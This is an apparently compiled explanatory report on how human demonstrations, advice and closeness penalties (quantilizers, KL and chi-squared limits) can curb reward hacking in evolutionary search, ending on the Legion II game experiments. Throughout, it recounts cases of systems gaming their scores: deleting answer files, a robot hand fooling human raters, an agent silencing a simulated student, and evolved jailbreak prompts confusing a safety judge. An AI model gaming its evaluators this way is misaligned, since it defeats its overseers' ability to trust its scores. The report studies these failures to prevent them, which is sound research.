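# Human demonstrations and heuristic advice in place of, or alongside, fitness functions in evolutionary search

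## Fitness functions, reward hacking and the forms of human guidance

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that keep a collection of candidate solutions, score each one, copy the better ones with small random changes, and repeat. The scoring rule is called the fitness function. Because it determines which candidates are copied, the search tends towards whatever the rule rewards, including things the designer never wanted.

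Human demonstrations (recorded examples of a person behaving acceptably) and heuristic advice (rules and hints that a person states) give the search information that the fitness function leaves out. Researchers have used both alongside a fitness function and sometimes in place of one. Such guidance may make the search faster. It may also stop the search from producing candidates that score well but do the wrong thing. Evidence for one of these benefits is often not evidence for the other.

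### The evolutionary loop

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The program copies a piece of data, changes parts of the copy at random, and uses a score to select which copies survive.

Take a panel of six lamps. The designer wants as many lit as possible, and writes each setting as six digits, with 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 for a lamp that is off. The fitness function counts the 1s. One turn of the loop goes like this:

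1. The program creates a random starting population of four settings: 111010, 110100, 010001 and 000100.
2. It evaluates them. They score 4, 3, 2 and 1. The piece of code that does the counting is the evaluator; in other systems the evaluator is a trained model or a person.
3. It selects parents. In the simple genetic algorithm that the lecture notes *Evolutionary algorithms* describe, selection works like a roulette wheel on which better candidates have wider slots. The scores add up to 10, so the four settings have a 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent chance at each spin.
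4. It varies the offspring. Say the wheel lands on 111010 and 110100. The program swaps their second halves, which gives 111100 and 110010, and then flips a digit here and there. If it flips the last digit of 111100, the result is 111101. That setting scores 5, more than anything in the starting population.

The offspring replace the parents and the program returns to step 2. Nobody has to specify how to light the panel. The loop is the same for a walking robot, except that each candidate is a controller and the score might be the distance the robot covers before it falls.

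Neuroevolution applies this loop to neural networks, the networks of simple connected units behind most modern AI. The digits become the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, and some methods also add units and connections. Each network receives input from its surroundings, acts for a while and gets a score at the end. Most neural networks learn differently, using an algorithm that calculates the direction (the gradient) in which to adjust every weight. According to *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, the estimate of that direction is so noisy on some tasks that it may mean nothing, and one might as well ignore it and search by trial and score. Evolution strategies search this way, trying random changes to the weights and shifting the weights towards the changes that scored best.

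### Reward hacking and deception

Reward hacking means scoring well on the fitness function while failing the designer's purpose. Suppose the designer of the lamp panel scores each setting with a light meter on the wall instead of by counting lamps, and subtracts a little for the electricity each lamp uses. If the third lamp hangs right in front of the meter, the setting 001000 may earn the best score while the room stays dark. In that case the search has correctly found the highest-scoring setting, but the score measures the light at the meter rather than in the room.

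*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping types. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, as with the light meter, and the fix is usually to rewrite the score. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a bug in a physics simulator, that lets a candidate reach the goal without doing the task. The fix is then usually to repair the environment. This report uses "reward hacking" for both types.

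Deception is a different failure, in which selecting for higher scores leads the search to a poor local optimum, a candidate that beats all its near neighbours but is still far from the best. Suppose the panel scores 5 with every lamp off, loses a point for each lamp switched on, and jumps to 20 only when all six are lit. Selection then favours switching lamps off, so the population settles on 000000, where any single change lowers the score. If mutation flips each digit with a probability of one in six, the chance of flipping all six at once is one in 46,656. The designer can trust this score, because a candidate that earns 20 points has lit the whole panel, but the search is unlikely to find that candidate.

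Real searches sometimes cross such valleys. Richard Lenski's team tested this in Avida, where small programs copy themselves and compete. The team watched for the evolution of a function that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. Lehman and colleagues report that about half of the populations evolved it. In several of these, the line of descent included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness in half. A search that accepted only improvements would have missed those routes.

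If a demonstration helps a population escape a local optimum such as 000000, the score rises, and the increase is evidence that the demonstration helped. With reward hacking, a rising score may instead be a symptom of the problem. Detecting it takes a second measure that the search is not optimizing, such as a person watching what the candidates do. Most older experiments on human guidance in evolutionary search recorded how quickly or how often the search reached a good score, so they measured escape from local optima and did not test for reward hacking.

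Better search might make reward hacking worse. *AI Finds A Way* describes a case from reinforcement learning, in which a single agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Martin Klissarov's team trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, with an extra reward based on a language model's sense of what progress in the game looks like. The agent passed the game's check for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down, in 40 percent of attempts, which was unprecedented. But the check only required a creature next to the agent to look like the Oracle. The agent stayed on the first level, ate a monster that causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby creature took on the Oracle's appearance. Earlier methods had not found this trick. The team speculated that the borrowed human knowledge had made their agent better at exploring, and so more likely to find rare loopholes.

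### What the documented cases show

The best-known cases of reward hacking by evolution come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would learn to walk. Fitness was each creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and scored well by falling over, because a single fall covers ground quickly. Some also somersaulted as they fell. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

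Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump, and his case is more instructive because creatures still scored well without jumping after he revised the fitness function. He first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced motionless towers. He then rewarded how far from the ground the creature's initially lowest block travelled. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which scored nearly ten times better by kicking off, toppling head first and swinging its foot into the air.

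The third case involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving the code. Its fitness function counts how many tests a program passes. For a broken sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave perfect scores to it and all the other candidates.

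Patching eventually worked for GenProg and Sims, but it does not always work. William Punch's team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got a solution with all the atoms at a single point. The physicists they worked with corrected the energy model, but the search then produced a solution that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Patching also requires someone to notice the exploit first.

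A case from geophysics shows why people would turn to human guidance. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard geological criterion as the fitness function. The resulting layouts scored extremely well, but an expert who looked at them immediately dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept. Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often omit what experts know implicitly, because it never occurs to anyone to rule out something so absurd. Demonstrations and advice are attempts to get that knowledge into the search earlier. However, this expert recognized a bad answer after seeing it, and he may not have been able to describe or demonstrate what a good one must look like.

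*AI Finds A Way*, the sequel to that collection, extends its scope from evolution to machine learning in general. It contains 26 first-hand accounts representing the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the others come from interviews, papers and posts. Some are plain successes, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. On reward hacking, the wider scope mainly shows that very different algorithms end up with similar exploits. Two simulated robots learned to move without using their feet: a six-legged one under an evolutionary method moved on its elbows, and a humanoid under reinforcement learning moved on its hips.

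Several of the accounts do concern evolution. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would generate a steady 25-kilohertz signal, but got a radio receiver instead. It picked up signals from nearby computers, which happened to be stable enough over the two-millisecond sampling window to earn a near-perfect score. More recently, the Rainbow Teaming project evolved prompts meant to make a language model give unsafe answers. A prompt's fitness was the probability that a second model would label the answer unsafe. The search found prompts so strange that they confused the second model too, and it began to label safe answers as unsafe. The archive filled up with attacks that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them, which was more robust.

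Neither collection measures how often reward hacking happens. Lehman et al. picked 32 anecdotes out of 90 submissions, called the result a "greatest hits" collection, and left it to future surveys to measure how often researchers meet such surprises. Dharna et al. asked colleagues for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially stories that could be seen as unsafe. Both sought surprises, so they exclude runs that went as planned. The collections prove that reward hacking happens to experienced people and in many kinds of system, but the rate could be one run in ten or one in ten thousand. They also don't show whether human guidance reduces reward hacking. Testing that would require running the same task with and without guidance and counting the hacks in each.

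### The forms of guidance and where they enter

The 2005 video game NERO combines most of the forms of human guidance. The player trains a squad of simulated robots whose neural networks evolve during play. *Interactive Neuroevolution*, another chapter of the textbook by Risi and his co-authors, describes the player's tools.

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person or other reference agent behaving acceptably. In NERO, the player takes over a robot and drives it around a wall to a flag while the game records what the robot senses and does at each step. Advice is a rule, hint or strategy that a person states without performing the task, for example, that a robot facing a wall should move forward and turn right. Shaping means changing the task or the score in stages so that the search starts with easier versions. A player might first reward robots for approaching an enemy, then for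 approaching while avoiding fire, and later add moving enemies and walls to hide behind.

Preferences and seeding are two further forms of human guidance that also matter outside NERO. A preference is a person's judgement that one candidate is better than another, made without stating a rule or giving an example. Seeding means putting human-made solutions into the starting population.

All of this has to enter the loop somewhere, and there are four places where it can: the starting population, variation, evaluation and selection.

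Seeding guides the search through its starting population. Experiments in Avida typically begin from a hand-written ancestor, a short program that can only copy itself. But if the fitness function has a loophole, seeded behaviour that is acceptable keeps its advantage only until something outscores it.

*AI Finds A Way* gives an example, again from reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate a huge number of videos of people playing Minecraft, and then trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. The agent still discovered a glitch that let it make an item appear without crafting it, by clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless, but the agent was rewarded for it. A version of the model with extra training on only the opening minutes of human games did not exploit the glitch. The researchers guess that people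 nearly always craft basic tools correctly in those minutes, so this version had a firmer habit of crafting correctly at the stage where the glitch could be used. If they are right, it matters a lot which behaviour the demonstrations cover, but this is only one case.

Human input can also enter through variation, the step that makes new candidates. NERO's designers translate a player's advice into a small piece of network and splice it into every robot's network, much as a mutation would add it. Demonstrations can also enter at this step. The game trains a robot's network to reproduce the recorded drive, then writes the changed weights back into the robot's genes so that its offspring inherit them. This is called Lamarckian evolution, after the biologist who believed that animals pass on what they acquire in life. In newer systems such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language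 model trained on human writing and code proposes the changes. Here too, selection can discard the human contribution. Later mutations can also alter the advice, and *Interactive Neuroevolution* concludes from the NERO experiments that advice "does not constrain evolution in the longer term". This is useful if the aim is faster search, but it means the advice can't be relied on as a safeguard.

Human guidance at the evaluation step changes the fitness score. NERO players do this with sliders that set how much the game rewards approaching an enemy, hitting a target or staying near teammates. A designer can also add points for behavior that resembles a demonstration.

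Finally, a person can do the selecting. On the website Picbreeder, users choose the parents of the next set of images from a group of evolved ones. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding variations on an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. A few generations later he had a picture of a car. A fitness function that measured resemblance to cars would presumably have discarded the alien face long before. Human choice got around deception in this case, and the experience inspired Stanley to devise a search method that has no explicit objective and favours novelty instead. The example isn't evidence about reward hacking, because there was no written objective to hack.

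### Constraining a fitness function or replacing it

The last distinction concerns what becomes of the original fitness function. Write f(x) for the fitness of a candidate x, and d(x) for how far its behaviour departs from the base distribution, meaning the range of behaviour found in the demonstrations. Ordinary evolutionary search looks for the x with the highest f(x). A designer who wants to constrain the fitness function keeps f and makes departures costly, for example by searching for the highest value of

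f(x) − λ·d(x),

where λ is a number that sets how heavily departures count. At λ = 0 the demonstrations have no effect, and as λ grows, staying close to them matters more and more. The designer could also set a hard limit, and accept only candidates for which d(x) stays below some threshold. To replace the fitness function is to drop f altogether. The search then rewards small d(x) and nothing else, or a person picks the parents.

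A constrained search can still find something better than the demonstrator did, because f continues to reward improvement. But it can also exploit any loophole in f that lies close enough to ordinary human behaviour. Replacing f with demonstrations removes those loopholes, but it also removes any reward for outdoing the examples.

Replacing a fitness function with human demonstrations still leaves something to exploit. In 1999 Peter Bentley and a group of musicians evolved dance music, for which nobody has a formula, by scoring each track on its resemblance to number-one hits. Lehman and colleagues call the results surprisingly good, and some of the music did well in clubs. But a computer measured the resemblance, so a track could in principle have scored well and sounded terrible. As a safeguard, a musician listened to the evolved samples and chose which ones to use.

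Human judges can be fooled as well. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects using a reward learned from human preferences instead of a hand-written one. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

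## Theory: how far closeness to human behaviour can limit reward hacking

A designer can use d(x), the distance from the demonstrations, as a penalty on the fitness score (f(x) − λ·d(x)), as a hard limit (d(x) ≤ b, with b fixed), or as a replacement for f. The lamp panel with the light meter shows how the three differ. Suppose the lamp in front of the meter earns 10 points, every other lit lamp earns half a point, and each lit lamp loses 1 point for electricity. A person demonstrates the setting 111011, which lights most of the room and scores 7. Let d count the lamps whose setting differs from the demonstration. The hack, 001000, switches off four of the demonstrated lamps, which puts it at distance 4, and gains half a point for each, which raises the score to 9.

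Under the penalty, the search stays at the demonstration if λ is above 0.5 and switches off all four lamps if λ is below it. If electricity cost twice as much, each lamp switched off would gain 1.5 points, and even a λ of 1 would fail. So the right λ depends on how much the hack raises the score, which the designer usually learns only after the search has found the hack. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) met this problem when they trained a language model in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Once the agent found a strategy that scored well enough, the fixed penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty heavy enough to do so kept the agent from learning anything, so they switched to a hard limit.

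A hard limit of b = 1 keeps the damage to one lamp, however high the hack scores. It also permits 111111, which is better than the demonstration, but the meter gives that setting only 6.5 points, so the search doesn't choose it. The limit allows the search to improve on the demonstrator, but f has to guide it to the improvement. If the demonstrator is poor, the limit may allow too little improvement. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a paper on robot learning, warns that a hard limit can keep a robot from behaving much better than the controller it started from.

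Replacement returns 111011 exactly, without the hack and without the sixth lamp.

### Quantilizers

The penalty and the hard limit both pick the highest-scoring candidate that the rules allow, which is where errors in the score are likely to be largest. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) instead picks at random from a larger group of high-scoring candidates. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by score and draws one from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

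Cutting the distribution down to a fraction q makes each surviving action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm (each action's harm times its probability, summed over all actions) can therefore rise by at most the same factor. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, states that drawing from the top 10 percent causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as drawing from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1 percent at most 100 times as much. The bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to write down. But it is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, so it gives little assurance if ordinary actions often go badly wrong.

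*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems for human demonstrations. Suppose the score leaves out only harms, and these lower the demonstrations' true performance by k points on average. Then a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the score may also leave out benefits, and these have no upper limit but the omitted harms do, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Quantilizing therefore suits cases where the score overrates candidates, as it does in reward hacking.

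Carey also tried the method on recordings of people playing three simulated tasks, with scores that were easy to hack. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. Reinforcement learning agents hacked all three scores. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective in every task, but plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of them. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, where it copied the top 1 percent of recordings. So most of the protection seems to have come simply from copying people. The theory gave a guarantee for only one task, a pinball game, and imitation did better than the quantilizers there.

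### Selection over many generations

Taylor's theorem covers a single draw, so applying its bound to evolution, which selects repeatedly, is an inference, though the arithmetic is simple.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 demonstrations contains a harmful exploit. A designer fills the starting population with demonstrations, keeps the top 20 percent by fitness in each generation, and copies the survivors to refill the population, without mutation. After two generations, only copies of the top 4 percent of the original demonstrations remain. After g generations, picking a random member of the population is equivalent to using a quantilizer with q = 0.2^g, so the exploit's share is at most 1/10,000 divided by q.

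| Generations | Equivalent q | Upper bound on the exploit's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | none (the formula gives 156%) |

The bound isn't overly cautious. In a population of 10,000, a single copy of an exploit that outscores everything else multiplies fivefold each generation and fills the population in the sixth. An exploit that scored badly would vanish in the first generation, but the designer doesn't know in advance which kind the demonstrations contain.

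Roulette-wheel selection multiplies an exploit's expected share by the ratio of its score to the population's average, with no fixed limit of five. An exploit that scores a thousand times the average can be expected to go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 in a single generation.

Mutation then takes the search outside the demonstrations. A behaviour that nobody demonstrated has a base probability of zero, so a bound that multiplies base probabilities cannot cover it. According to Carey, if a strategy gives any chance to an action outside the demonstrations, its worst-case loss has no limit. Seeding a population with human solutions may well speed up the search, but on its own it gives no lasting guarantee against reward hacking. A designer who wants one has to compare candidates with the original demonstrations in every generation. Drawing each generation afresh from the demonstrations would also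 hold the factor at five, but the search would hardly count as evolution because no changes would accumulate.

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) is a precedent for connecting population search with quantiles. It analyses what the method optimizes by repeatedly adapting a distribution over proposed solutions. Compounding can also occur with a single agent. An agent that quantilizes ten successive decisions separately, at q = 0.1 each, can make one particular sequence ten billion times as likely as people would, and MIRI lists repeated games among quantilization's known weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes another difficulty with long tasks. An agent that has to travel between high-reward states spends little time in them, which can greatly weaken a quantilizer's guarantee.

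### A bound for correlated proxies

Unlike the quantilizer bound, which assumes nothing about the quality of the score, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the score correlates with what the designer wants, and so can sometimes guarantee that true performance improves. The paper studies reinforcement learning, which optimizes a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy is the score the designer can write down. The two must have a correlation r above zero over the situations and actions that a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, produces.

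By their definition, reward hacking happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, the designer might reward average speed because higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes in normal driving. The optimized policy makes its cars block the on-ramps. Average speed rises because highway traffic flows freely, but the drivers stuck on the ramps never get to work.

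This definition gives a clear threshold, but it is narrower than what people usually mean by reward hacking. A search that starts from clumsy demonstrations could exploit a loophole and still not count as hacking, because it does slightly better than the demonstrators.

Write P for the policy's gain over the base policy on the proxy and T for its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. The bound is

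T ≥ (1/r) · (P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has truly improved. Dropping the constants leaves the penalized objective of maximizing the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ depends on r, so that a better proxy needs a lighter penalty.

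The formula can also be applied to the evolutionary example, though this is again an inference. After one generation each survivor is five times as common as before, so χ² = 4. If r = 0.8 and the scores follow a normal distribution, the top fifth scores 1.40 standard deviations above average (P = 1.40), and the bound guarantees a true gain of (1.40 − 1.20)/0.8 = 0.25. After two generations P is 2.15 but χ² is 24, and the bound drops to −0.98. The bound then no longer rules out reward hacking, though it doesn't show that hacking has begun. Guaranteeing a true gain through five generations would require r to exceed 0.997.

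The bound also requires the new policy to do only things the base policy sometimes does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a somewhat tighter version by training against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. Their version has the same limitation. The correlation does not constrain the true reward where the reference policy never goes, which is where mutation takes an evolving population, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

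In practice the penalty can work well. In the traffic simulator, the true reward (in thousands) was −2.3 for the base policy, −57.4 after training on the proxy alone, and −1.15 after training with a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together. Laidlaw and colleagues scored every policy on the true reward as well as the proxy, so these results are direct evidence about reward hacking. However, the −1.15 is for the best of several penalty weights, and a designer who can't see the true reward would have trouble picking that weight.

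### KL divergence and heavy tails

The usual penalty in language-model training is on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Keeping the top fifth of a population costs log 5, or 1.6 nats. Any behaviour that Q never produces costs an infinite amount, which is KL's great attraction as a safeguard. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some outcomes to others, has no such feature. A budget of 0.01 lets the search do something no person would ever do, one time in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit of this kind the only actions that become more likely are the ones that are best according to the flawed score.

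Maximising a score f under a KL penalty of weight λ has an exact solution, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses to show how errors grow. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each behaviour by exp(f/λ) and rescales, so the exponential also magnifies any spurious part of f. Suppose an exploit appears in 1 of 10,000 demonstrations and scores 10λ higher than every other behaviour. Its weight relative to the others rises by a factor of about 22,000, which gives it 69 percent of the probability.

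Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if the error in f stays within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M·√(KL/2), so a limit on KL also limits the damage. But a single generation that keeps the top fifth already raises this bound to 0.9M, so the bound constrains evolution very little.

Without such a range the cap can disappear. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential, then some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A search could add about 10 points to the average by raising the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent, which takes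 a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. It could add about the same amount by raising the chance of scoring above a million to 1 in 100,000, which takes only 0.0003 nats, so more extreme hacks need less divergence for the same gain. With exponentially thin tails, each of these changes would take about 10 nats.

If the extreme scores come from scoring errors, the search selects for those errors without any real improvement. For example, a language model might write normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produce a string that breaks its evaluator.

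Chi-squared divergence, by contrast, is about 100,000 for the first move in this example and 100 million for the second, so a limit on it would rule out the extreme hack first. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes a close relative of chi-squared. A fixed limit on this divergence restricts how far the score can inflate, at least for tails that thin out faster than a power law such as 1/t³. For KL, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees under light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

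The theorem proves only that bad policies exist within the limit, not that training finds them. When Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models (networks trained to predict human ratings of text), the tails looked mostly light. They also prove that if error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no ceiling, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit, although they doubt that the independence holds in practice. A physics simulator with a bug that supplies free energy seems likelier than a reward model to produce enormous scores, but this is a guess, because their experiments did not measure the tails of simulator scores.

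Evolutionary search can have the same problem even if it never calculates a KL divergence. Kwa et al. also consider a search that keeps only candidates scoring above a threshold, which is close to selecting the top fraction of a population. In their model, each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has much heavier tails than the quality, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the survivors falls back to that of the unselected population, because nearly all of them passed the threshold through error. If the error's tails are thin enough and quality has no upper limit, the survivors' average quality keeps rising.

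### What the distance measure misses

Even if the tails are light and the designer has chosen a sensible budget, distance doesn't distinguish a good direction from a bad one. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, where the score wrongly awards a point to the second. Raising the first output's probability to 70 percent is a large step (0.28 nats), and it cuts the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second's from 33 to 40 percent is a tiny step (0.013 nats), but it increases the error to 0.40. Closeness to people therefore guards against exploits that people rarely commit, but if the score overrates something people often do, a search can exploit that without moving far from human behaviour.

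The designer also rarely has the true distribution of human behaviour, only a model trained on a sample of it. Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap undermines even a hard KL limit. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it can't rule them out, and the search can exploit that probability. They prove that after any event without precedent in the data, a policy that nearly maximizes the flawed score can stay close to an ideal imitator, if both the event and the score are simple to describe. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

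Cohen et al. used the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student. The agent's reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it used much of the budget early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and staying silent used almost no more of the budget. Even with 10 nats, the agent moved a good part of the way towards silence. If Mixtral matched human conversation exactly, a 10-nat budget would allow behaviour found in about 1 in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen et al. doubt that real teachers ignore their students that often. A judge model preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of comparisons.

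As a remedy, they propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it, and asks for help when too little probability remains. Staying close to this imitator provably means staying at least as close to the person. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and they concede that any such limit may keep the system from performing far better than humans.

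The measure d may also omit relevant features of behaviour. Two candidates that agree on the features it includes are equally far from the demonstrations, so they receive the same penalty for any given λ, and only f determines which ranks higher. Under a hard limit, either both pass or both fail. So neither the penalty nor the limit discourages a hack that changes only the omitted features.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested policies in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, using a proxy reward that gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that its choice of dose in any given situation stays close to the base policy's. Over time the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A distance that compares only doses does not detect this, but one that also compares the patient's states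 does. With no penalty, true reward fell to −599 (in thousands), against −73 for the base policy. The best penalty on doses alone brought it back to about the base policy's level, and a chi-squared penalty on states and doses together raised it to −48.

In evolution, measuring distance between genomes would be a mistake, because a mutation that alters one weight in a network may turn a walker into a tumbler. A limit on genetic distance from a human-made ancestor therefore does not limit departures in behaviour. Wahi makes the same point about prompts, where a one-line edit can change a model's behaviour a great deal and a long addition may change little.

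Listing every relevant feature by hand is as hard as writing a complete fitness function. Laidlaw et al. instead train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and use its success to estimate the distance between the two. That network is also an evaluator, and behaviour it misclassifies as the base policy's carries no penalty.

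## Simulation experiments that add demonstrations to a fitness function

Seeding a population with demonstrations gives no lasting protection against reward hacking. A designer can instead use the demonstrations in every generation, for example by briefly training each candidate on them before scoring it. Bryant and Miikkulainen (2007), in *Acquiring Visibly Intelligent Behavior with Example-Guided Neuroevolution*, tried this on a strategy game without changing the fitness function. They wanted game characters whose behaviour looks right to the people watching, even where other behaviour would score better, and were not trying to prevent reward hacking.

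### The Legion II game

In Legion II, five Roman legions defend a province of 331 hexagonal cells against barbarians, who arrive one per turn for 200 turns. A barbarian collects 100 points for each turn it spends in a city and 1 point for each turn in the countryside. A legion destroys a barbarian by moving onto its cell. Fitness depends on the pillage rate, the barbarians' points as a percentage of what they could have collected with no legions on the map. A lower rate is better. With three cities, a good team keeps one legion in each city and uses the other two to hunt barbarians.

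Bryant's (2006) dissertation, *Evolving Visibly Intelligent Behavior for Embedded Game Agents*, reports that evolution produced this division of labour without human help. But the garrisons kept stepping out of their cities and back in for no apparent reason, and on average half the cities were empty. This sometimes let a barbarian into a city for a turn, and sometimes let a garrison catch one that would otherwise have pillaged the farmland for many turns. The losses and gains roughly balanced, so selection didn't remove the habit. Bryant expected players to ridicule such behaviour in a commercial game.

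This is a borderline case of reward hacking at most. The legions kept pillage low, as the score was meant to measure, and stepping in and out improved their score little or not at all. But they didn't look as if they were guarding anything, a requirement the score left out. Bryant could have patched the fitness function by adding a small penalty for every move. He thought that in a complex game, finding and tuning all the necessary penalties might take as long as programming the behaviour directly.

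### Training on recorded moves

All five legions use the same neural network, which has 39 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 7 outputs, but each legion senses the map from its own position. The network has 13 inputs for each of three kinds of object (cities, barbarians and other legions): one for the legion's own cell, six for the neighbouring cells, and six that roughly indicate what lies further away in each direction. The seven outputs represent staying put and moving in each of the six directions, and the legion takes the action whose output is most active.

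Bryant recorded himself playing. For every move, the game stored the legion's 39 sensor readings and the action he chose for it. Each game had five legions and 200 turns, so it produced 1,000 pairs. He played twelve games under each of two doctrines and held back the last game of each set for testing, which left 11,000 training pairs per doctrine.

Under the doctrine L0, a garrison never leaves its city. Under L1, it may step one cell out to destroy a barbarian next to the city. Both doctrines include a safety rule that a garrison must end its turn closer to the city than any barbarian. The barbarians move after the legions, so one at the same distance could get into the city first. Under L1, a garrison may therefore step out to destroy a single barbarian but must stay in if two are next to the city. Bryant followed these rules when he played but never gave them to the program.

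The evolutionary method keeps a separate breeding population for each of the network's 17 hidden and output neurons. A generation runs as follows:

1. The program draws one neuron from each population and assembles them into a network.
2. It takes a random sample of the recorded moves (5,000 of them in the main experiment) and makes one pass of backpropagation, the standard gradient method for training networks. If w stands for the network's weights and E(w) for its error in predicting the player's moves, the new weights are roughly w′ = w − η·∇E(w), with the step size η set at 0.001.
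3. The trained network plays a game, and the pillage rate determines its fitness.
4. The program writes w′ back into the genes of the 17 neurons and credits each of them with that fitness. This is the Lamarckian step.
5. Once each neuron has played three games, each time with different partners, the program ranks the neurons in each population by average fitness and breeds mainly from the best.

Bryant and Miikkulainen ran this for 5,000 generations. Steps 3 and 5 don't use the recordings, so resembling the player helps a network only if it also lowers the pillage rate. The demonstrations influence the search only by changing the candidates that selection acts on.

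The experiments compared the method with evolution that never used the recordings, and with plain imitation, which used only backpropagation for 20,000 passes over all 11,000 moves.

### How closely the legions followed the player

One measure was how often a network chose a different move from the player's in the held-back game. Bryant and Miikkulainen put the mismatch at about 50 percent for unguided evolution and 15 to 20 percent for guided evolution. Bryant's dissertation gives figures for each doctrine, and for L0 the unguided mismatch is much higher than 50 percent:

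| | L0 (garrison stays in the city) | L1 (garrison may step one cell out) |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, unguided evolution | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| Mismatch, guided evolution with large samples | 14–19% | 20–27% |
| Pillage rate as the sample of recorded moves grows | worsens from about 4% to about 6% | improves slightly |

Picking one of the seven actions at random would give a mismatch of 86 percent, so unguided evolution matched the L0 player not much better than chance. The L1 player also moves in and out of cities, though for a reason, so the unguided garrisons' constant movement matched his actions more often than the L0 player's.

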